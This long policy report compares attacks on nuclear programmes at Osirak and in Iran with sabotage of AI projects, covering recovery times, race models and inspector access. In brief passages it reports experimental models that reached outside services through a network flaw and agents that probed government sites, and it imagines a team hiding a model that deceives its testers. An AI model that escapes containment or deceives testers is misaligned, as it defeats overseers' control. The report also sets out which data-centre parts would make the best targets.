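When a government responds to an attack by working faster, the extra effort has less time to make up for the damage if the project was already close to its goal. For example, an attack might set a project back three years and lead the government to work 50% faster. If the goal was ten years away, the government now reaches it in 8.7 years, sooner than if nobody had attacked. If the goal was two years away, it now takes 3.3 years, a delay of 16 months.

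### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Israel said it had set Iraq back at least a decade, and many Western officials came to agree.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Iraq's Osiraq reactor would ever have led to a bomb. Estimates of the plutonium it could make ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. To collect enough for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move radioactive rods some 1,200 times in front of French technicians, whose government could cut off the fuel.

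Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. In an article quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome*, she writes that Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget devoted to nuclear weapons until June 1981, but had all three by September. Saddam Hussein also freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and later put him in charge. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, recalls in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that the bombing made him and his colleagues angry enough to do military work.

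Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts the increase at tenfold. Reiter's figures match those that Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave on American television in 2003, and Reiter notes that an inspector who had once written with Hamza came to think Hamza exaggerated. The comparison is also uneven, because if Iraq had no weapons staff before the raid, the 400 scientists must have belonged to a largely civilian programme. The effort clearly grew a great deal, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

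The new programme was also much harder to detect. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings, hide heat sources, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

### Whether the raid bought time

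Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter considers the best of its kind, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that this was slower and harder. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was harder. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

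Reiter replies that the reactor would not have produced a bomb by 1991 either, because inspectors would probably have caught any attempt to divert plutonium. Iraqi scientists also had not yet solved problems such as making the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core.

Much of the delay after 1981 came from bad management. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes scientists who spent their days blaming one another in meetings and would not give Saddam bad news. By 1987 they knew they would miss the breakthrough they had promised for 1990. She thinks Iraq would still most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The 1991 bombing missed important parts of the programme, which inspectors had to find and destroy.

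Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon before the raid. In 1975 he had publicly called the reactor purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Iraq had been at war with Iran for nine months when Israel attacked. In 1981 the programme's organisation, secrecy and technical method changed. Inspectors would probably have blocked the route that Israel closed, but they could not see the one Iraq took next. A better-run state might have built a bomb that way.

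### Which programmes recover

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of every case since 1941 in which one state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. Most of the attacks took place during wars, and only two came in peacetime, at Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria.

The peacetime attacks worked better, according to Carpenter and Grufman's 2011 summary, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*. Fuhrmann and Kreps say this was partly because Iraq and Syria had each put their main facility in one place, and because France refused to help Iraq again after the raid. In 1991, by contrast, the coalition did not know where many Iraqi sites were. But two cases are too few for firm conclusions, and governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed.

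*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an earlier paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps, found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. The attackers cared more about what the other side might do with a bomb. If the same is true of AI, a government that threatens to retaliate for sabotage may deter a nervous rival less than it expects, and so has more reason to prepare to rebuild.

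Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that whether a state rebuilds after an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear program is. A state with little more than a research reactor may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have careers invested in doing so. Syria, which had relied on North Korean engineering, never rebuilt its reactor. By this measure, the United States and China would both count as advanced in AI, while a country that imports its chips and rents its models would be closer to Syria.

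### Iran after each act of sabotage

The IAEA's counts show how quickly Iran recovered from Stuxnet. About 4,920 centrifuges were enriching uranium at Natanz in June 2009, and 3,772 in August 2010. The number rose to 5,184 by February 2011 and 8,808 a year later. Stuxnet held the number of working machines below its June 2009 level for well over a year, but the delay to the programme was shorter because output per machine rose. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* estimates that the cyberattacks delayed the programme by only months.

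Not everything Iran did after an attack was necessarily a response to it, since Iran had already planned some of it.

| Attack | What Iran did next | What it had already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | More than doubled its working centrifuges by early 2012 | Natanz had room for about 50,000 machines, and Fordow was under construction inside a mountain |
| Natanz explosion, July 2020 | Announced a new assembly hall inside a mountain nearby | It had been putting its main enrichment halls underground for nearly two decades |
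| Natanz power failure, April 2021 | Announced enrichment to 60% two days later | It had enriched to 20% since January, and Khamenei had raised the idea of 60% in February |
| Bombing, June 2025 | Kept digging near Natanz and later covered tunnel entrances at Isfahan with soil | It had announced another enrichment site the day before Israel attacked |

The fastest of these replies came in April 2021. Power failed at Natanz on 11 April, and on 13 April Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far above any level it had produced before. It began doing so within days. President Hassan Rouhani presented the step as a response to the sabotage.

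Iran could move that quickly because it used advanced centrifuges in a separate plant at Natanz while crews were still replacing the broken ones. Talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement had opened in Vienna five days before the sabotage, so enriching to a higher level gave Iran something to bargain with. The sabotage probably determined the timing and gave Rouhani a justification, but Iran was already able to enrich to that level.

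The AI equivalent would be a government that lost one data centre to an attack and announced the same week that it was letting its AI systems do more of the research at another. Before calling this retaliation, an outside analyst should check whether the government had ordered the chips and approved the plan before the attack.

### Iran since June 2025

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had hoped that being so close to a weapon would give it leverage. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) judges that the strategy failed because it provoked the attack Iran wanted to avoid. Enriching uranium to 60%, which Rouhani had called a reply to sabotage, therefore helped bring on a much larger attack four years later.

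Estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. A leaked early American assessment put the delay at only a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated up to two years. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* argued that Iran was unlikely to be able to restart the programme at all. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025), written before the American bombing, argued that Israel could not destroy what Iranians had learned about enrichment and that better centrifuges would let them rebuild faster.

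The enriched uranium may have survived too. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believed that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but his inspectors had not been able to verify this before war broke out again in February 2026. Bombing is a poor way to get rid of such material, because if it only buries a tunnel's entrance, the owner can dig the material out later.

Iran has also kept building deep underground. The site near Natanz lies under a mountain, and analysts who studied satellite images in 2023 thought its halls might be 80 to 100 metres down, about as deep as Fordow or deeper. Digging there began well before the 2025 strikes, so it was more likely a response to the 2020 sabotage than to the bombing.

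Iran has found it harder to hide its nuclear work than to bury it deep underground. A contributor to *Special Roundtable on Iran* argued that Tehran would struggle to rebuild its centrifuges without Israeli intelligence finding out and more strikes following. The United States and Israel did attack again after eight months, for reasons that went beyond any rebuilding. Because they attacked again so soon, nobody knows how fast Iran would have recovered otherwise.

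### What an AI project would have to replace

Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon's Gulf sites, but both recoveries depended on how much spare capacity the companies had elsewhere. Normal waiting times for parts are a better guide to how long a frontier AI project would need to rebuild.

| Part | Usual time to replace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | Hours to days | Clean copies in several places |
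| Advanced chips | About six months, or longer in a shortage | Taking chips from other users |
| Large transformers | Two to three years | Spares, or units from another site |
| Large gas turbines | Four years or more | Many smaller generators |
| Data-centre building | Four months in an existing shell, two years or so from nothing | Empty factories with a power supply |
| Chip factory | Four to five years | Very little |
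| Senior researchers | Years | Colleagues and written records |

In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Large gas turbines ordered that year were often due for delivery around 2030. In 2024, however, the AI company xAI took only 122 days to install 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

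Ordinary customers face these waits. After an attack, a government could push its own project to the front of the queue or take chips and transformers from companies that were using them. The United States could do this within its own borders, though it would still need Taiwan's factories. If a country buys its chips abroad, the sellers may refuse, as France refused to rebuild Osirak. The attacker may be one of the sellers or an ally of one.

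The speed of rebuilding depends on the part that takes longest to replace. A developer with a warehouse full of new chips can't use them until it has a power transformer, so a few spare transformers might save more time than several thousand spare chips.

### What survives when the machines are gone

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single large drive. An engineer could copy it to another country in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A checkpoint that lets training resume also holds the optimiser's records and might be seven times as large, so copying it would take a little over three hours. If a missile hit the data centre the morning after the checkpoint was copied, it would destroy the machines but perhaps only a few hours of training.

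Knowledge of how to train the model also survives an attack. If researchers have found a method that gets the same result with half the computing power, a team that then loses half its chips can still do what it could before the discovery. The attacker cannot undo the discovery, and the team can use it on any replacement machines it finds.

Killing the researchers would do more damage, but the nuclear record suggests it seldom stops a large programme. The Arms Control Association concludes that murdering scientists had no material effect on Iraq's programme, and apparently none on Iran's up to 2012. A frontier AI company employs hundreds of people who know how its models work. But some training recipes depend on a few people's experience, and a new team working from their notes might repeat expensive mistakes.

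Each backup of the weights gives spies another copy to steal, and a rival that steals the model has less need to sabotage it.

### The costs of spreading out, digging in and hiding

Spare capacity is the simplest protection. By industry estimates in 2025, a gigawatt of AI data centre cost around $50 billion, most of it for the equipment inside. Keeping a fifth of that capacity idle would tie up around $10 billion, much of it in chips that newer ones would soon outperform. A company could instead use the spare machines to serve customers and take them back after an attack, but those customers would then lose the computing capacity they relied on.

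Spreading one training run over many sites used to be very inefficient because the machines had to keep exchanging results. If each training step of the trillion-parameter model lasts ten seconds, a site that sends its full 2 terabytes of updates at every step needs a link of about 1.6 terabits a second. Sending them only once every 500 steps reduces that to 3.2 gigabits a second. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, cut communication by roughly this much on small models with no loss of quality. Larger models may lose some efficiency, and the cables between sites give the saboteur a new target.

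A large AI data centre is harder to bury than a uranium enrichment plant. A small centrifuge plant uses little electricity and gives off little heat, so Iran could put one inside a mountain. A data centre turns nearly all its power into heat, so a buried gigawatt site would still need a cooling plant at the surface, as well as a substation. An attacker could shut the site down by hitting either. The chips, which are the hardest part to buy, would survive but sit idle until repairs were finished.

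How deep a state needs to build depends on which enemy it fears. The United Arab Emirates has considered underground data centres since Iran hit Amazon. A Shahed drone usually carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, and a thick concrete roof might protect the chips from that. The American bombs that hit Iran's Fordow plant weigh about 13,600 kilograms each. The Emirates fear Iran more than the United States, so they could settle for reinforced buildings, buried cables and scattered cooling units. Even that would be expensive for the 26-square-kilometre (approximate) complex planned in Abu Dhabi. If China feared American bombers, it would have to dig as Iran did, and Fordow took about five years from the first excavation to the first enriched uranium.

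Delaney notes that this kind of protection takes so much time, effort and money that it might itself let a rival catch up. The rival would then have gained much of what it wanted without attacking.

Secrecy slows a project in less obvious ways. Saddam forbade his scientists to seek help abroad, and progress picked up only after his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took over, ignored the rule and bought equipment in Germany. A hidden AI project would have to buy its chips through intermediaries and recruit people who could not publish or tell friends where they worked. Its leaders would hear less outside criticism and might be tempted to skip testing. The site might not stay hidden, since private researchers already estimate the size of data centres from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment.

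Spreading an AI project across several sites appears to give the most protection against missiles for the money, since the sites can be ordinary ones and no single strike stops the work. It protects less against hackers, who may be able to reach every site through the same software.

### Losing 30% of capacity for six months

Suppose a developer expected to finish a training project in six months, but an attack removes 30% of its computing capacity for those six months. If capacity is not otherwise growing, the developer completes 70% of the work by the original deadline and needs another 1.8 months to finish.

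Growth changes the answer. Let effective capacity mean the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and let it grow by a factor of *G* each year. If growth continues after the attack, and the missing 30% returns at the end of the six months, the developer makes up the lost work with much better resources. The delay in years is

$$d = \frac{\ln\left[1 + 0.3\left(1 - G^{-1/2}\right)\right]}{\ln G}$$

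The attack might also stop capacity from growing, perhaps because new chips have to replace broken ones. The last column of the table assumes that effective capacity stays at 70% of its old level for six months, then returns to the old level and starts growing again.

| Growth in effective capacity | Delay if growth continues | Delay if growth stops for six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
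| 1.5 times a year | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times a year | 1.0 month | 4.5 months |

Fast growth nearly halves the delay if the attack spares the developer's future capacity, and more than doubles it if the attack doesn't. This is because a developer growing tenfold a year plans to do most of the work late, on capacity it does not yet have. A saboteur who understood this would aim at substations, unfinished buildings and chip deliveries, as Ukraine did when it hit Sberbank's unfinished centre at Balakovo.

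The source of the growth matters for the same reason. Researchers can keep improving their methods after an attack destroys their machines, although they need some chips for testing. A shortage of electrical transformers, however, can halt new construction for years. A developer that gets most of its growth from new methods is therefore closer to the middle column.

A short delay can still be serious. A rival growing at the same rate as the fast-growing developer adds about 21% to its effective capacity during the one month that developer loses. At the slower rate, a rival adds only about 6% during a 1.6-month delay.

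## What a hurried rebuilding costs in AI safety

A developer that has lost a month to an attack can make up some of that time by testing less. Its safety margin is the time and effort it can spend on testing and securing a system before a rival overtakes it. An attack can shrink this margin even if it doesn't damage anything the safety researchers use.

### How an attack shrinks the safety margin

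After an attack, engineers who would have been checking a new model have to restore checkpoints and move jobs to other sites. The rival keeps working, so the attacked state's lead narrows. The attack also makes the rival look more dangerous, and leaders who would have accepted a one-month lead may now want three months.

Hurried engineers make mistakes, including in the barriers that contain the AI. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training for 11 days after experimental models used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Engineers who had to move a training run to unfamiliar machines within days would have more chances to leave such a gap.

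A government that fears another attack also tends to favour small, secret teams, and it may shut out the outside evaluators who would have checked their work. Fewer people then see worrying results. Saddam Hussein's nuclear scientists would not give him bad news, and a team that had promised to restore a national lead in AI might be just as reluctant to report that its new model deceives its testers.

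Safety work also competes with research for chips, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a sense of how much. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each job needs, a developer with 100 units of capacity gets 83 units of research done. If an attack destroys 30 of those 100 units, research output falls to 58. Switching off the monitoring would raise it to 70 at once, recovering nearly half the lost output.

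### A developer eight months ahead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its rival and plans to spend three of them on safety. An attack then sets it back five months, leaving a three-month lead. If it still spends three months on safety, it will finish level with the rival. If it insists on staying two months ahead, it has one month left for safety.

More generally, let *L* be the lead, *d* the delay from the attack, *k* the lead that the developer insists on keeping and *P* the time it planned to spend on safety. The time it has left for safety is

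$$\max\left[0,\ \min(P,\ L-d-k)\right]$$

| Delay from the attack | Safety time if it keeps a two-month lead | Safety time if it keeps a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 5 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | None | None |

In the middle column, the first three months of delay take no time from safety work, because the developer had three months to spare. Each further month of delay removes a month of safety work. The last column shows the effect of fear on a government that wants one more month's lead, or believes its rival is one month closer than it had thought. After a five-month delay, that government gives up the last month of testing.

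The example assumes that safety work delays everything else, but developers do much of it alongside training. It also has little bearing on a developer that was already behind, because that developer had no lead to use up.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of how competition erodes safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

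A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore not compete as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

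$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses this level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If an attack halves the lead, that chance rises to 60%. If the attack also raises the enmity between the teams to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

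| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Better information usually raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its safety level, while one that knows nothing cannot react. The last row is an exception because when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can lower the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

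A government that has just been attacked will probably spy harder on its rival. If it finds that the rival is far behind, it has time to be careful, but if it finds that the race is close, it may skip tests it would otherwise have run.

Secrecy is not always safer, however. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace. The two results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level only once. Firms that choose repeatedly can both go slowly, but each needs to see that the other is still doing so. If an attack drives both sides' projects into hiding, neither side can see the other's pace.

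### Whether to race or pause

In other recent models, each state faces a starker choice between racing and pausing. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence, and a state that pauses avoids that risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how uncertain the states are about the technology.

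Both states pause if they think that losing control would be terrible enough, but race if they are nearly level and fear the rival's victory more than a disaster. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. An attack that wipes out most of a lead pushes the states towards being nearly level, when the temptation to race is strongest.

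*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the bleaker conclusion that greater danger does not slow the race at all. In a simplified version of its argument, whoever deploys first has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that does harm *D* to each side. If there is no disaster, the winner gains *V* and the loser gets nothing. Going first is worth 0.85*V* − 0.15*D*, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.15*D*. Going first is therefore better by 0.85*V*, however large *D* is.

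The disaster cancels out because the rival will deploy anyway. If one state's pause would persuade the other to pause too, waiting would be worth 0, and racing would be worthwhile only if *D* were less than about 5.7 times *V*. The models therefore differ largely in whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race begins, find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Sabotage happens in the middle of a race and gives the victim good reason to doubt that the saboteur would reciprocate restraint, so the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway fits it better.

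Nobody has measured how an attack on an AI project changes the safety work there. After the strikes on Yandex and Amazon, there were figures for outages and lost data, but none for tests that developers shortened or skipped. The closest evidence about behaviour comes from a laboratory game in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players in pairs repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

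The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no difference. Their other findings come from exploring the data afterwards. When an opponent chose unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it in the next round rose by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, although the difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment supports the idea that fear of losing encourages recklessness, but it does not show how a government would behave, because the players risked only their own winnings and could not sabotage one another.

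### What safety measures cost in 2026

Recent pauses and proposals give some idea of how much a developer can improve safety in one month or three. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

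In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a longer delay of 60 to 90 days between training a much more capable model and using it to improve later models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

Such a wait can delay a project by more or less than its own length, because it applies to each new model but research continues with the older ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence in total. The table compares their estimates and OpenAI's pauses with the time the developer in the example could spare, which was up to six months before the attack and one month after it.

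| Measure | Delay | Affordable before the attack? | Affordable after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Up to 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 37 days | Yes | No, by about a week |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 126 days | Yes | No |

Whether the developer can tolerate the 14-day wait depends on which milestone is used to measure the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks, which the developer could still tolerate. Lifland also estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks sets the developer back just two or three days if other research continues. A developer with little time left might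 therefore do better to delay a run than to stop all its work.

The attacked government may also drop safety rules that would delay it only slightly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Restarting a sabotaged run at another site would require redoing some of that documentation, and hurried officials might waive the requirement.

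A long lead helps safety only if leaders are willing to give up some of it. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by a lot and meant to keep it that way, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. If the developer in the example kept all eight months of its lead, it would have no time for safety even without an attack.

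It is also unclear whether three months would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, the developer was already heading for danger before the attack, and the attack's worst effect may be to make a joint slowdown less likely.

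### How sabotage might make AI safer

An attack could reduce the danger if it delayed a reckless project and let a careful one finish first. If the reckless leader had a 40% chance of causing a disaster and the careful follower 10%, swapping their places would cut the risk by three-quarters, provided the former leader did not stay close enough to make the new one hurry. But the saboteur decides who is reckless, and most governments trust their own developers more than a rival's. Lifland, who favours an immediate pause and an international deal, would try to slow China down if negotiations failed, so that the United States could develop AI as slowly as possible without losing. Chinese officials could make the same case for slowing the United States.

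The value of a delay depends on what safety researchers can do in that time. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up. *Against racing to AGI* sets out a contrary view that researchers learn to control AI mainly by studying the most capable models and using them as assistants, so slowing the frontier also slows safety research. On either view, attacking an unfinished data centre would harm safety less than corrupting existing models, because researchers could keep studying the models they had.

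A state that discovers how vulnerable its project is may also accept limits on it. This is part of what supporters of MAIM hope for, and it is plausible if leaders conclude they cannot win. The nuclear record is mixed. Syria gave up after losing its reactor, but Iraq and Iran stepped up their work.

Damaged hardware might even force a pause that nobody would have chosen. OpenAI used its September pause to tighten security and cut off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A sabotaged developer could use an outage in the same way if it still had chips for testing. In the example, if researchers completed their three months of safety work while engineers made repairs, the developer would be three months ahead with its tests finished. But researchers cannot test a model that the engineers have not yet trained, so they could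 do only part of the work early.

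## Shutting out inspectors and outside evaluators

A state whose AI project has been attacked could shut out the people who test its models, or any foreign inspectors it had agreed to admit. Iran's nuclear programme offers a precedent. Since 2020 Iran has responded to sabotage and bombing partly by closing the programme to the IAEA, and by late 2026 the agency's inspectors could visit only one power station.

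### Why an attacked state withdraws access

A state can end inspections within days, with little effort and without killing anyone. This punishes the attacker by denying it information it wants. Iran also meant to punish the IAEA, which Iran Daily complained had failed to condemn the June 2025 bombing. A state can later offer to readmit inspectors in exchange for concessions such as an end to sanctions. In the meantime, it can rebuild without revealing which machines survived.

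The attacked state may also fear that inspections help the enemy choose targets. Inspectors learn where the most valuable equipment is and who works there. In 1999 American newspapers reported, and officials partly confirmed, that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, but the details of a refusal can help. A government that wants to bargain says what it wants in return for access. One that fears air strikes will probably worry most about revealing maps, layouts and staff names, and might still let inspectors weigh material at a place it chooses.

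### The law of December 2020

On 27 November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Iran blamed Israel. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law on the nuclear programme. The killing probably sped up its passage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*.

Iran's parliament used anger over Fakhrizadeh's assassination to press for sanctions relief. Article 6 of its bill gave the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal two months to restore Iran's banking links and oil sales. If they failed, the government had to end all inspections beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement. The English text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* doesn't mention Fakhrizadeh or demand anything of Israel.

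The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires the basic agreement, which lets inspectors check the material and sites that a state has declared. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them visit other places at short notice. The 2015 deal added more measures, including monitoring of the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's extra measures on 23 February 2021. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records the agency's objection that Iran could not lawfully drop this duty on its own.

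Two days before the deadline, the two sides had agreed on a stopgap under which cameras would keep recording but Iran would hold the footage. According to The Iran Primer, Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and delete them if it did not. The arrangement lapsed on 24 June 2021 with the sanctions still in place.

That same month, somebody sabotaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras and said it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used them in the attack. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea and offered to let Iran examine the cameras. No public evidence supports Iran's suspicion. While inspectors stayed out, the workshop reportedly made parts for about 170 centrifuges, roughly enough for one cascade, a linked group of centrifuges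 that enriches uranium.

Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute in December, but footage was missing. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 more cameras because of a quarrel with the IAEA's board, not an attack.

### From the bombing of 2025 to the war of 2026

IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. They had planned to see a newly declared plant at Isfahan that day. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attack began. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons, and they left on 4 July.

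On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, and the president signed the law on 2 July (JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*). The Stimson Center says the law bans new cameras, access and reporting, and leaves Iran's Supreme National Security Council to decide when to cooperate again. DW reported that, according to state television, the condition was guaranteed security for nuclear sites and scientists. Iran did not leave the NPT, so it could still threaten to do so.

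On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility, including the bombed ones. Grossi told the board that Iran then opened almost all its undamaged facilities in Tehran (IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*), but it opened none of the bombed sites.

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile begun to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had first cut inspections to get sanctions lifted, but its refusals helped bring the UN sanctions back on 28 September. Iranian officials called the Cairo arrangement void, and Iran formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded details of the uranium.

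In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA wrote to Iran asking to check the contents, and Iran replied that the tunnels had suffered an illegal attack, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after a round of talks in Geneva.

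### After the June memorandum

The memorandum that Iran and the United States signed on 17 June 2026 provided for diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. But the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) sets no date for inspectors to return to the bombed sites. A week later, Grossi said that inspections "will indeed take place", while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access before a final agreement (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). A senior Iranian diplomat said access would also require an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

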